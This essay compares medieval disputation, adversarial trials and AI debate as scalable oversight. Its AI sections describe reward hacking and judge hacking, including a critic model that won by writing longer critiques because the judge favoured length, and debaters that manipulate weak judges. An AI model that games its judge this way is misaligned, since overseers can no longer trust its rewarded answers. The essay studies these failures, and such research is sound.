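# Does Adversarial Debate Find the Truth? Evidence from Disputation, Courts and AI Oversight

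## What a formal dispute is, and two things it can reward

A formal dispute is an exchange under rules in which two parties argue opposite sides of a question and someone else decides between them. Medieval universities used such disputes to teach, and common-law courts still use them to try cases. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied a version in which two AI systems argue and a person or weaker system, usually one that knows less than they do, decides. Supporters argue that an opponent has a motive to look for mistakes an author would miss. Descartes objected in 1637 that he had never seen the disputations of the schools reveal a previously unknown truth. Both sides may have a point, since a dispute can expose an error and still train the people in it to defend errors.

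### The same parts in a university, a court and an AI lab

The disputation, the university form of formal dispute, became part of the curriculum in the thirteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Literary Forms of Medieval Philosophy*, most scholars agree that it came to be held over two sessions. In the first, participants brought arguments for and against a thesis, and a student, called the respondent, answered them under a master's supervision. The party attacking the thesis was called the opponent. In the second, the master gave his own answer, called the determination, and replied to the arguments on the losing side. University statutes required masters to hold a set number of disputations, sometimes as many as one a week. Universities also ran exercises in argumentative technique, which had their own rules for opponent and respondent and where the aim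 was simply to beat the other party.

In a trial, advocates take the place of the students. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, a typical American rule for lawyers, an advocate must present the client's case "with persuasive force" but need not give an impartial account of the law. The lawyer may not offer evidence they know to be false, and must tell the court about a directly adverse legal authority if the other side has missed it, but may leave most of the opposing case to the opposing lawyer. When the other side is absent, as in a request for an emergency order, the lawyer must disclose every material fact they know, whether or not it helps the client.

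Justice Potter Stewart stated the theory behind this division of labour in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Herring v. New York* (1975), writing that "partisan advocacy on both sides of a case" best gets the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. The trial judge had refused to hear a closing argument before finding a man guilty of attempted robbery. The prosecution had only two witnesses, and they contradicted each other. The complainant testified that he and a police officer were together when they came across the accused at about 6:45. The officer testified that they had separated at about 6:30, and that he next saw the complainant and the accused an hour later, on opposite sides of a street. Stewart thought the defence lawyer might usefully have pointed this out, and the Court set the conviction aside.

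*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. The systems then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one system's gain is the other's loss.

All three settings have a question, opposed parties, rules about turns, a judge, and something to gain by winning. But the judges differ a good deal. A medieval master normally knew more than the students disputing, and had to answer the losing arguments in public. A juror usually knows less than the advocates do, and the judge in an AI debate knows less than the debaters almost by design.

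### Finding the flaw and holding the position

Suppose two engineers argue before a manager over whether the design for a footbridge is safe. Ana, who drew the design, argues that it is safe, and Ben's job is to argue that it isn't. Ben notices that Ana's calculation spreads the crowd evenly across the deck, but on the night of the town fireworks everyone will be leaning on the same rail. If the manager rules for Ben because of that, the ruling rewards him for finding something out.

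Ana can now rerun the numbers with the crowd on one side, and perhaps say that the bridge needs a stiffer deck. Or she can say that she has built eleven bridges, none of which has fallen down, and that Ben has never built one. This has no bearing on the rail, but it may well convince a manager who can't do the calculation, and the ruling then rewards her for holding her position whatever the reasons. Ben can do the same. He must argue against the design even if it is fine, and a long, grave speech about resonance might persuade the manager to reject it. The traditional word for arguing to win by any means that work on the audience is eristic.

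On a scoreboard these wins look alike. The scoring rules of a real experiment make this exact. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had pairs of people argue for two rival answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. The judge finished with a probability for each answer. Write *p* for the final probability on the true answer, *q* for the final probability on a given debater's answer, and *t* for the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. Then:

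- judge's score = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*
- debater's score = log₂ *q*

Suppose the judge prolongs the debate three times and stops at 80% for answer A. The debater for A scores log₂ 0.8, or about −0.32, and the rival scores log₂ 0.2, or about −2.32 (zero is the best possible score). These scores are the same whether A is true or false. Only the judge's score depends on the truth: −0.47 if A is true and −2.47 if it is false. The debaters are scored on what the judge believes, so truth affects their scores only if a judge is harder to move towards a false answer than towards a true one. Irving and colleagues expect this to be the case. Their central claim is that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

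### Three questions for the evidence

Whether a kind of dispute finds the truth is really three questions:

1. Does the exchange bring out the relevant facts and flaws?
2. Does the judge decide better because of it?
3. What does arguing do to the arguer's own judgement?

A dispute can expose a flaw without improving the decision. This happens if Ben mentions the crowd at the rail and the manager dismisses it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Michael and colleagues found failures by both debaters and judges when they reviewed the debates their judges had got wrong. In 46% of those mistakes, the debater for the true answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round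 or immediately after switching sides, so nobody had a chance to answer the reasoning behind the decision.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different selections of true statements can win the same debate. A debater can therefore choose one that also shapes what the judge believes about something else, even if the judge decides the debate correctly.

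Ana may also leave the meeting more confident in her bridge than when she came in, whichever way the manager ruled, and no one could learn this from the ruling. Changing the arguer is a side effect when people argue, but it is the whole purpose when developers train AI systems on verdicts.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Developers train a language model on a large amount of text and then adjust it with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between the model's answers to a prompt, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI system makes the choices instead.

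Either way, whoever gives the verdict has to be able to tell good work from bad. People can often do this for tasks they couldn't perform themselves. For example, Irving and colleagues note that a person may be unable to demonstrate a backflip using a robot's controls but can recognise one on sight. An answer to a hard question may be harder to judge, because its flaw can be too subtle for the reader to catch. Michael and colleagues warn that if raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, training will produce models that merely sound truthful. Raters' preferences also depend on things like length, persuasiveness and agreement with their own views, as Liu and colleagues note, and a model can learn to supply these.

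This is a case of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in training by exploiting flaws in how trainers give it, without doing the task better. Reward hacking that exploits a systematic error of the judge, such as a bias toward long answers, is called judge hacking.

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the general term for methods meant to let weaker supervisors reliably judge the work of stronger AI systems. Such methods are already needed. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies, and that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight. Yet according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading lab using a scalable oversight protocol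 of this kind in production. Public knowledge of AI debate therefore comes from theory and experiments.

Debate changes both what the judge reads and who gets the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Google model in two roles. As proposer it solves a mathematics problem, and as critic it argues that the solution is wrong. The judge, a weaker model that stays fixed during training, reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The proposer's reward is *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight for the proposer give rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. Without a critic, a proposer that finds a type of wrong answer that the judge accepts can keep earning reward by producing it. Debate also rewards the same model, in its role as critic, for showing the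 judge what is wrong with that answer.

The critic is there to prevent judge hacking, but its reward comes from the same fallible judge, so it can hack the judge too. This happened in preliminary runs without a word limit, where the critiques got much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length.

Experimenters also differ on who chooses the sides. Many assign each debater an answer, so that one of the two has to argue for something false and is an advocate in the full sense, rewarded for winning with whatever side it drew. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the proposer give its own answer and let the critic agree or disagree, which makes the critic more of a checker. (They also separate all this from the "multi-agent debate" in which several models discuss a problem and take a vote. That method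 has no judge.)

### Used once, or used for training

A judge can read one debate and decide, as a court does, with only that decision at stake. Trainers can instead run many thousands of debates and reward the winners, so that the verdicts change how the debaters behave afterwards. Irving and colleagues intended debate for training, after which the system would answer questions directly, without a debate.

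Most experiments have tested the one-off use, because it takes fewer resources and seems sensible to check first. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that their own tests are a proxy for debate between trained systems, and that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters whose training is complete. The proxy could mislead in either direction. A judge that slightly favours long speeches may do well enough over a hundred debates between systems that haven't been trained to exploit that preference, then do badly once systems trained on its verdicts have learned to exploit it. In the other direction, critics that are of little use at the start might improve with training.

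### Better than what?

The judge's accuracy means little without a comparison. The simplest baseline is the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the possible answers. There is little point in holding a debate if it doesn't improve on that baseline.

The more usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer, often taking questions from the judge. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant the setup to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which an expert may be misleading you and you have no way to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is the judge in a consultancy.

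Beating consultancy is weaker evidence for debate than it sounds. *Confirmation bias* (2025) highlights Khan and colleagues' finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were right less often as a result. Debate can therefore outperform consultancy just by misleading judges less, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably an easy baseline to beat. Some experimenters therefore use open consultancy, where the consultant picks the answer it will defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also uses double consultancy, where the judge reads separate cases for the two answers and neither consultant replies to the other, so any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from the replies.

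### What each kind of evidence can show

Records from the ancient and medieval schools show which rules people settled on over centuries when they worried that disputants would argue only to win. We can't learn from these records what the same students would have believed if they had never disputed. The philosophers' disagreement over the practice is mostly useful for suggesting why arguing might improve or harm someone's thinking.

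Mathematical models reach stronger conclusions from less evidence. Economists have modelled rival advocates before a judge, and computer scientists have modelled AI debate. Both can prove what follows if the parties play as well as possible and the judge errs only in specified ways, but they cannot prove that real judges err only in those ways.

Experiments on people can address all three questions, including the one about the arguer, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after they argue. A single experiment rarely addresses all three. Liu and colleagues had 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In some of the debates, one side was given a manipulative style. This design can show what sways a judge, but the debaters were AI systems, and the researchers did not examine how arguing affected them. The stakes were also low,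 since participants earned only fifty cents for a correct verdict.

Researchers can run enormous numbers of debates with AI systems (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million calls to their models). They can also train a debater on verdicts and measure how its arguments change, which would be unethical to do with a barrister. But experimenters need to have the right answer already to score a verdict, so they work with mathematics, code and comprehension questions, while supporters of debate most want to use it for questions whose answers nobody knows.

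## Records of disputation in the ancient and medieval schools

People debated under formal rules long before there were universities. In Athens in the fourth century BC, one person would state a thesis and another would try to refute it by asking questions, most of which called for a yes or a no. The questioner tried to gather admissions, one at a time, that together implied the opposite of the thesis. Socrates questions people this way in Plato's dialogues.

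### Aristotle's bad partner

In *Topics*, Aristotle noticed that people argue by question and answer for different reasons and should behave differently depending on the reason. A pupil should say what he thinks. In a competition, the questioner needs to appear to be having some effect, and the answerer needs to appear unaffected. But nobody had worked out what an answerer should grant when people were examining a question together, so Aristotle tried to.

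Aristotle's main rule is that a proof should start from things more widely accepted than its conclusion. Suppose the answerer maintains the unpopular thesis that every lie is wrong. The questioner is then trying to prove the popular view that some lies are all right. If he asks whether one ought to protect a friend from a murderer, the answerer should say yes. If he asks whether any act is right so long as it does more good than harm, the answerer should refuse, because that claim is more doubtful than the conclusion it is meant to support. The answerer need not believe his own thesis. If he is defending someone else's, Aristotle wants him to answer as that person would.

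Aristotle did not object to arguing for an assigned side, but he wanted the answerer to try attacking the thesis himself before defending it. He also thought the exchange was useful only if both parties cooperated, since an answerer who won't admit the obvious can stall a good argument. In disputing as elsewhere, he says, "a man who hinders the common business is a bad partner". He makes an exception for people who are merely competing, because only one of them can win and so they have no common business. AI debate deliberately puts the debaters in that position.

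Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* describes how people argue when they only want to win, which he calls foul fighting. Their first choice is to refute the opponent. Failing that, they try to catch him in a fallacy, push him into a paradox, trick him into bad grammar or, as a last resort, make him repeat himself. Merely appearing to do any of these is enough for them. They make the argument long, because it is hard to keep many things in view at once, and they speak quickly. They also make the opponent angry, for instance by openly trying to cheat, and state their conclusion as though they had already proved it.

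He had a respectable reason for teaching this, which was that someone who falls for other people's fallacies will probably fall for his own when thinking alone. But some of his advice to the answerer is hard to distinguish from the unfair tactics. He says that an answerer facing a contentious opponent should guard against seeming to be refuted. Where opinion on a subject is divided, he recommends changing the terminology because he says this will make the position irrefutable.

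### A disputed question, step by step

Scholars in western Europe recovered both books in the mid-twelfth century. The historian Novikoff (2013), in *The Medieval Culture of Disputation*, thinks they helped turn a growing taste for argument into a method. By 1215, when a papal legate issued the earliest surviving statutes of the University of Paris, disputations were regular enough that the statutes set their days and times.

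As Novikoff notes, Thomas Aquinas kept the structure of a classroom disputation in his textbook, the *Summa theologiae*. One article asks whether every lie is a sin. The arguments below are from that article. In a hall in Paris, with students to speak them, they might have come out like this:

1. The master announces the question in advance.
2. One bachelor (a student who has finished the first degree) acts as opponent and attacks the thesis that every lie is a sin. In the Book of Exodus, he says, the midwives lied to Pharaoh to save newborn Hebrew boys, and God rewarded them, but God doesn't reward sin. Besides, one should choose the lesser evil, and a lie is a lesser evil than a murder, so one may lie to prevent a murder.
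3. Another bachelor, the respondent, says that God rewarded the midwives for their goodwill and not for the lie that came of it.
4. In his determination the master says that every lie is a sin, because words are by nature signs of what the speaker thinks, and it is a misuse of them to signify something he doesn't think.
5. He then turns to the objections. The argument about murder fails, he says, because harm is not the only thing wrong with a lie, so one can't justify lying by comparing harms. One may, however, prudently keep the truth back.

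The master decided whether to uphold the thesis, however well or badly the respondent had defended it. The opponent's objections were useful even if they failed, because the master had to explain why they failed. A jury, by contrast, can find for one side without addressing the other side's best point. In the example, the master's reply also drew a distinction between lying and keeping quiet, which neither student had offered.

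The obvious weakness is that so much depended on the master. He picked the question, he often had a view on it before anyone spoke, and the Church limited the answers he could give. In 1277, for example, the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions that he believed people in the university were teaching. Masters also prepared most of the surviving written versions, so they could leave out any student objections they couldn't answer.

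### Questions from the floor

Twice a year, in Advent and Lent, a master could hold a quodlibetal disputation (from *de quolibet*, "about anything at all"), in which the audience set the topics and he didn't know them beforehand. The practice began among the Paris theologians around 1230. According to Novikoff, the university stopped its other activities for these sessions, and churchmen and civil officials came as well as students. In the twentieth century, Palémon Glorieux catalogued about 325 of these disputations, with over 6,000 questions in total.

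An open session makes it harder for a master to avoid unwelcome objections, and it also puts his reputation at stake in front of a crowd. In the mid-thirteenth century, a chancellor of the university compared the professors to fighting cocks, pecking and clawing at each other.

Novikoff retells a fourteenth-century sermon writer's story in which the theologian Albert the Great is disputing before the whole university when the devil walks in, disguised as a boy. The devil puts three arguments too deep for Albert to understand, and Albert leaves the session beaten. That night he paces his cell until a voice gives him the key to the answer, and the next day he goes back and wins. The story illustrates why it helps to separate the argument from the determination, since a person who is right may have no reply ready but may find one overnight.

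Somebody asked Aquinas at one of his quodlibetal sessions, probably in 1271, whether a master determining a theological question should rely more on reason or on authority. He answered (*Quodlibet* IV, q. 9, a. 3) that it depends on the purpose of the disputation. If the purpose is to remove doubt about whether something is so, the disputant should cite authorities that the other party accepts, such as the Old Testament when disputing with Jews, and use natural reason with people who accept no authority. But a master in the schools disputes in order to teach, so he has to give reasons that get to the root of the matter and show his hearers how the thing is true. If he settles the question by authority alone, they will be certain that it is so but will have understood nothing.

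Aquinas explains well what a student might gain from a disputation, but his account is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to use one to discover something. Judging by his examples, the doubt he wants to remove is the other party's, and in the classroom the master already knows the truth he wants his hearers to understand, so in both cases the person who decides the question is not the one who needs the answer.

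### A game of defending falsehoods

Students of logic also practised a kind of disputation that was not meant to discover anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes the most common form, in which the opponent puts forward a statement, usually false, and the respondent agrees to uphold it. The opponent then proposes further statements one at a time, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each one.

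The standard rules are those of the logician Walter Burley. For each new statement, the respondent considers the statement he agreed to uphold, everything he has conceded since, and the opposite of everything he has denied. He must concede the new statement if it follows from these together, and deny it if its opposite follows. If neither follows, the statement is irrelevant, and he answers from his knowledge of the real world. If he doesn't know whether it is true, he says that he doubts it.

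Here is a short game, adapted from one in the encyclopedia.

| Statement | Correct reply | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oslo is the capital of Italy. | Accept | It is false but possible, so the respondent can agree to uphold it. |
| Oslo is north of the Alps. | Concede | Nothing accepted so far settles it, and it is true. |
| The capital of Italy is north of the Alps. | Concede | It follows from the two statements above. |

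The opponent now calls time, and those present can discuss whether the respondent answered well. He did, even though he has just agreed to something false about Italy. He would have lost if he had admitted halfway through that Oslo is not the capital.

The order of the statements matters. Suppose the opponent had started with "The capital of Italy is north of the Alps". Nothing accepted so far would have settled this, and it is false, so the respondent would have had to deny it. He would then also have had to deny that Oslo is north of the Alps, because he had already accepted that Oslo is the capital.

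A clever opponent can go much further by proposing "Either Oslo is not the capital of Italy or the moon is made of cheese". The first half is true in the real world, so the whole statement is true and the respondent must concede it. But the respondent is still upholding the claim that Oslo is the capital of Italy, so it follows that the moon is made of cheese, and he must concede that too. The opponent can use this method to make him concede any statement that is consistent with the false one they started from.

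Another logician, Roger Swyneshed, proposed in the 1330s that the respondent should test each statement against the original falsehood alone and ignore his other answers. This makes the respondent's job much easier, and the order of the statements no longer matters. But in the game above, he would now uphold that Oslo is the capital of Italy, concede that Oslo is north of the Alps, and deny that the capital of Italy is north of the Alps. Swyneshed accepted that the respondent's answers would contradict each other in this way.

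Nobody has yet given a fully satisfactory explanation of why people played this game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One proposal is that it was a way of reasoning about what would follow if something false were true. The trick with the cheese counts heavily against this, because nobody thinks the moon would be made of cheese if Italy moved its capital to Oslo. Others connect the game with the defence of a thesis, partly because some European universities still call the parties to a doctoral examination opponent and respondent. On this account the respondent is defending his background beliefs, which show in his answers to the irrelevant statements. But then the thesis he defends is not the statement he agreed to uphold. More recent scholars see the game as an exercise in keeping track of one's commitments. Read, in *Obligations and Disputations*, favours accepting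 a medieval author's own explanation that the art trains the respondent not to grant two incompatible things at once.

If the game was training, students were practising how to hold a position regardless of the facts. That may have been harmless, since everyone knew the statement was false, and noticing that you have contradicted yourself is useful if you want to be right. Logicians had no standard notion of a consistent set of statements when the game first appeared, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their work on its rules helped significantly to develop one. But students who practised defending whatever they were given might have started doing the same outside the game. Read reports that no record of an actual game has been found, only discussions of the theory, so we are unlikely to find out whether they did.

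### Contending for vanity

People at the time thought that disputation was often practised badly. The Dominican encyclopedist Vincent of Beauvais wrote in the thirteenth century that hardly one disputant in many thousands was modest, and that the rest disturbed the truth instead of explaining it. In 1317 Pope John XXII complained that the obsession with disputing was producing quarrelsome academics who wasted their time on useless questions. A 1344 statute of the Collège de Sorbonne in Paris required the master to impose silence if the disputants seemed "to contend for vanity rather than truth".

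I would not rely on Vincent's numbers, and popes had their own reasons for wanting theologians to be quieter. The statute is better evidence, because the college wanted its students to dispute and still made a rule against one way of doing it. We can't tell from it how often a master had to use the rule, or whether he could distinguish vanity from enthusiasm.

John of Salisbury, a twelfth-century English scholar, left a more specific complaint. He began his studies in 1136 on the Mont-Sainte-Geneviève in Paris, a centre for logic, and then moved on to other teachers and subjects. In his *Metalogicon* (book 2, chapter 10), he describes returning years later to see the companions he had left there. They were still studying logic, but he found that they had made no progress on the old questions and had not added even one small proposition to what they knew. He wrote that they had changed only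 in losing all sense of moderation.

According to De Wulf's *History of Medieval Philosophy*, John ranked logic first among the basic arts of language and valued it as training for the mind. He concluded that it helps other studies but is "bloodless and sterile" if left to itself. His story is also the closest these records come to a controlled comparison, since he and his friends started in the same place, and they went on disputing after he left. But it compares one man with a few others, all of whom chose their own paths, and John tells the story himself.

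### Disputations that one side could not win

In July 1263 King James I of Aragon had the Jewish scholar Nachmanides dispute in Barcelona with Pablo Christiani, a Dominican friar who had converted from Judaism. Christiani set out to prove from the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and commentary, that the Messiah had already come. Aquinas recommended arguing from the other side's authorities in this kind of disputation. Nachmanides asked for freedom of speech, and the king granted it.

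Nachmanides replied that the sages of the Talmud lived after Jesus, and that they lived and died as Jews. If their writings showed that they believed in Jesus, he asked, why had they not converted, as Friar Pablo had? By Nachmanides' own account, the king later gave him 300 coins and told him that he had never heard anyone defend an unjust cause so nobly. Even in this flattering version, the king, who judged the debate, admired the argument without changing his mind about the cause.

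The two records of the Barcelona disputation of 1263 come from interested parties, and they disagree about who won. Nachmanides's account has him winning, while the Latin report has him reduced to silence and states that the Christian faith is too certain to be a subject of dispute. The aftermath is clearer. In August the king ordered offending passages removed from the Talmud. Nachmanides published his account, the Dominicans pursued him for it, and he left Aragon for good.

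The disputation at Tortosa in 1413–14 was even more unequal. Benedict XIII, one of three rival claimants to the papacy, summoned rabbis from across Aragon and Catalonia to answer another convert, and kept the sessions going for well over a year. According to a Hebrew account, he told them at the start that he had not called them there to find out which religion was true. Many Jews converted during those months, including some of the delegates. Their communities were under severe pressure and had lost their leaders to the proceedings, so the conversions should not be counted as a success for argument. In 1415 Benedict forbade Jews to study the Talmud.

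These disputes show that a debate can have no effect on the decision, even with an able opponent, a promise of free speech and a real flaw exposed in public. They provide little evidence of how well students reasoned in a Paris classroom, because they were not university exercises.

### Novikoff's defence

Novikoff believes that historians have accepted the complaints too readily and inherited a caricature from later critics such as John Locke, who dismissed the schools' disputations as learned gibberish. He replies that Locke had learned to argue in the tradition he was attacking, and that its method of argument made possible every challenge to the schools' curriculum from Luther to Leibniz. Luther is a good example, since the Ninety-five Theses of 1517 were propositions for an academic disputation. The Wilson Quarterly's *In Defense of Scholasticism* (2012), which summarises an earlier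 article by Novikoff, traces the logic, rigour and critical thought of early modern Europe to medieval disputation.

Disputation required people to state the case against their own views and answer it in public, which gave dissent a place it might not otherwise have had. It also left thousands of pages in which masters set out objections to their own conclusions, often better than the objectors could have.

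But much of Novikoff's evidence is about how far disputation spread. He follows it from the lecture hall into debate poems, church music and public spectacle. This shows that the practice was popular and influential, but not that it made anyone a better judge of what is true. The larger claim, that it made people more critical, is hard to test because nearly everyone who studied at a medieval university had to dispute, which leaves nobody to compare them with. Critics such as Luther and Locke had to dispute too, as did the masters whose arguments they considered nonsense.

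## The philosophers' case against disputation, and the replies

René Descartes also had to dispute, as a student at the Jesuit school of La Flèche. He gives his opinion of the exercise in *Discourse on the Method* (1637), while explaining why he held back his work on physics. He admits that opposition might show him his errors and might help others understand whatever he had got right. But he says he had already tried his opinions on friends, on people who were indifferent to him, and on a few whose envy would make them look for faults his friends were too fond of him to see. They had rarely raised an objection he had overlooked, unless it was far from the subject.

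He then makes three claims about the disputations of the schools:

1. He has never seen them bring to light a truth that nobody knew before.
2. Each party wants to win, and so works on a plausible case instead of weighing the reasons on both sides.
3. People who have long been good advocates "are not afterwards on that account the better judges".

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, disputing might discover nothing and still train excellent judges. Descartes merely doubted that practice as an advocate makes someone a better judge, whereas John Locke, some decades later, thought it made them a worse one.

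### Complaints older than Descartes

Plato had already distinguished two ways of arguing. In *Meno*, Socrates defines shape as what always accompanies colour, and Meno asks what he would say to someone who claimed not to know what colour was. Socrates replies that he would tell an eristic questioner, one who argues to win, that he had given his answer and that it was the questioner's job to refute it. With a friend, he would start again from something the friend agreed he knew.

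In *Gorgias*, Socrates says that people who disagree often end up accusing each other of spite, until the bystanders are annoyed with themselves for having listened. He says he would rather be refuted than refute someone else, since it is better to get rid of one's own false belief than another person's. In Book VII of the *Republic*, he warns that the young treat argument as a game when they first discover it and, like puppies, enjoy tearing at whoever comes near. After refuting many people and losing to many others, they stop believing what they used to believe. Plato's future rulers therefore don't begin dialectic, his name for serious philosophical argument, until they are thirty.

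In *On the Art of Discussion* (1588), Montaigne considered discussion the best exercise for the mind, but suggested that the law should punish disputes along with other verbal crimes. A badly conducted dispute made him angry and then unfair, and he thought that faults like this one might serve to correct other people, as hanging a man does. He liked to argue, but only with a few people and for his own benefit, and he thought that showing off one's wit in front of the great was unworthy of a man of honour.

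Francis Bacon, in *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), blamed the procedure of disputation more than the disputants' tempers. The schoolmen raised objections to every assertion and then answered them one at a time, mostly by drawing distinctions. Bacon argued that a science is strong when its parts support each other, like sticks bound in a bundle, and that someone who sees the whole can then answer the small objections together. He compared this to lighting a room with one great light instead of carrying a small candle into every corner.

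### Whether disputation discovers anything

Others had asked before Descartes what all this arguing had found. In Cicero's *Academica* (45 BC), the Roman general Lucullus criticises the Academic sceptics, who held that nobody can know anything for certain. The sceptics said they argued for and against everything in order to find the truth, and Lucullus says he would like to see what they have found. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tells a similar story about the scholar Isaac Casaubon, who asked what people had concluded in the hall of the Sorbonne when his hosts showed it to him and told him that people had debated there for centuries.

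The schools had reached a few conclusions, though Descartes complained in 1637 that they had found nothing. In 1335 William Heytesbury of Oxford wrote *Rules for Solving Sophisms*, a handbook for students who had to dispute over puzzling sentences. It includes the theorem that a body speeding up steadily from rest travels as far as it would in the same time at half its final speed. For example, a cart that accelerates steadily from 0 to 10 metres per second in ten seconds covers 50 metres, the same as a cart that does 5 metres per second throughout. Galileo published a proof of this theorem in 1638. Heytesbury may well have worked it out at his desk rather than in a disputation, but he was writing for people who disputed about words like "faster" and needed to be exact about them.

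Descartes's reports about his own critics are weaker evidence than they look, because he also decided which of their objections were new and relevant. He says that every critic he met seemed to him less rigorous or less fair than himself. Even so, he invited readers of the *Discourse* to send objections to his publisher, and he circulated his *Meditations* (1641) before publication so that he could print the objections with his replies.

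One of the objectors was the theologian Antoine Arnauld, whose objection also applies to the *Discourse*. Descartes had said there that whatever we conceive very clearly and distinctly is true, and that we can be certain of this rule only because God exists and is perfect. But his proof that God exists depends on things he conceives clearly and distinctly. Arnauld asked how Descartes avoided reasoning in a circle. Descartes answered that we need God's guarantee only for things we remember perceiving clearly, not for things we are perceiving clearly now. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer works, so the objection was relevant.

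Berquist (1964), in *Descartes and Dialectics*, argues that Descartes needed opponents by his own standards. Descartes wanted clear and distinct ideas but admitted that they can be hard to identify. He also held that contradictions arise only from obscure and confused ideas. So an opponent who leads you into a contradiction shows that at least one of your ideas is less clear than you thought. This is a good reply to Descartes's low opinion of critics, but it is less effective as a defence of the schools, because Arnauld was writing a letter to be answered in print, with no master presiding and no contest to win.

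Locke objected more generally, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1689), that showing someone he is in error is different from giving him the truth. He was criticizing the use of maxims, such as "it is impossible for the same thing to be and not to be", which the schools treated as the foundations of knowledge. He suspected that maxims had become important because disputes needed a way to stop. A skilled opponent could always find another argument, and a skilled respondent another distinction, so the schools agreed on some propositions that neither was allowed to deny. These could silence a man by making him contradict himself, but Locke says that Isaac Newton proved new things by finding intermediate ideas that connected the ones he started with.

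Leibniz answered in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue in which one character presents Locke's views and another replies with Leibniz's own. He finished it around 1704, but Locke died that year and Leibniz left it unpublished. He pointed out that reducing a proposition to absurdity proves its opposite, and that geometers could hardly do without such proofs. Suppose someone claims that there are only finitely many prime numbers. If you multiply them all together and add one, none of them divides the result. But every whole number above one has a prime factor, so the list was incomplete. Refuting the claim therefore also shows everyone present that there are infinitely many primes.

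Refuting one position proves the other only when one of the two has to be true. Immanuel Kant thought that some famous disputes didn't meet that condition. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he sets out two arguments about whether the world had a beginning. If it had none, an infinite series of past states has already come to an end, but an infinite series can't be completed. If it did begin, there was an empty time before it, and nothing in an empty time could make the world begin at one moment rather than another. Because each side wins by refuting the other, Kant observed, whichever side is allowed the last attack will always win.

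Kant advised watching such a contest, or even provoking one, without trying to pick a winner, and asking whether the parties were fighting over nothing (A423/B451, in the standard page numbering). He called this the sceptical method. If one person says a thing smells good and another says it smells bad, they may both be wrong because it has no smell. Kant believed that both sides were wrong in the same way about the size and age of the world, because we never encounter the world as a completed whole.

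If Kant was right, a dispute had helped to reveal something that neither party was arguing for. A judge who had to find for one side could not have announced it. But Kant recommended the method only for this kind of philosophy and thought mathematics did not need it.

### Plausible cases and honest weighing

Descartes said that disputants were occupied with "making the best of mere verisimilitude", meaning that they tried to make their side look true. How bad this is depends partly on whether anything better than the probable is attainable. Descartes had decided as a young man to treat anything merely probable as virtually false, whereas the Academic sceptics thought the probable was the best anyone could get. According to Cicero, they argued on both sides of a question to draw out something true or as close to the truth as possible. He thought this also left them freer than other philosophers,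 most of whom had joined a school before they were old enough to judge it and then clung to it as if a storm had thrown them against a rock.

Cicero's method avoids part of Descartes's complaint, because someone who argues both sides has a reason to look for the good arguments on each. But Locke, in *Of the Conduct of the Understanding* (1706), was suspicious of this too. He had met bookish people who collected arguments for and against everything they studied. He thought this was more innocent than collecting them for one side only, but that it only helped people talk at length on either side, without helping them judge which was right.

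Locke agreed with Cicero that most questions have only probable answers, and he based one of his best objections to the schools on this. In mathematics a single proof settles the matter, but where there is no proof, one has to examine and weigh all the arguments on both sides. A school disputation was decided by a single argument, which Locke compared to balancing an account by looking at one payment and one debt when there were a hundred others. For example, ten considerations might bear on whether a town should move its market and, taken together, favour moving it. If the disputants argue only about the drains, and the person who opposes the move is right about them, that person wins the dispute even though the town should move the market.

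He also thought that disputing ruined the words people used. In the *Essay*'s chapter on the abuse of words, Locke argues that if people can earn a reputation by never running out of things to say, they will find ways to blur what their words mean. He mentions philosophers who were subtle enough to prove that snow is black. One ancient argument for this, which Cicero attributes to Anaxagoras, was that snow is frozen water and water is black. A dispute about it might go like this:

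1. The opponent argues that snow is water, that water is black, and that snow is therefore black.
2. The respondent draws a distinction. Water is black in a deep well, he says, but not in a drop.
3. The opponent replies that snow can be deep too.
4. The respondent distinguishes two kinds of depth.

Such a dispute can go on for hours without anyone checking the facts. Locke describes the same division of work, in which the opponent uses the vaguest terms he can and the respondent draws as many distinctions as he can. He thought this let someone win without truth or knowledge.

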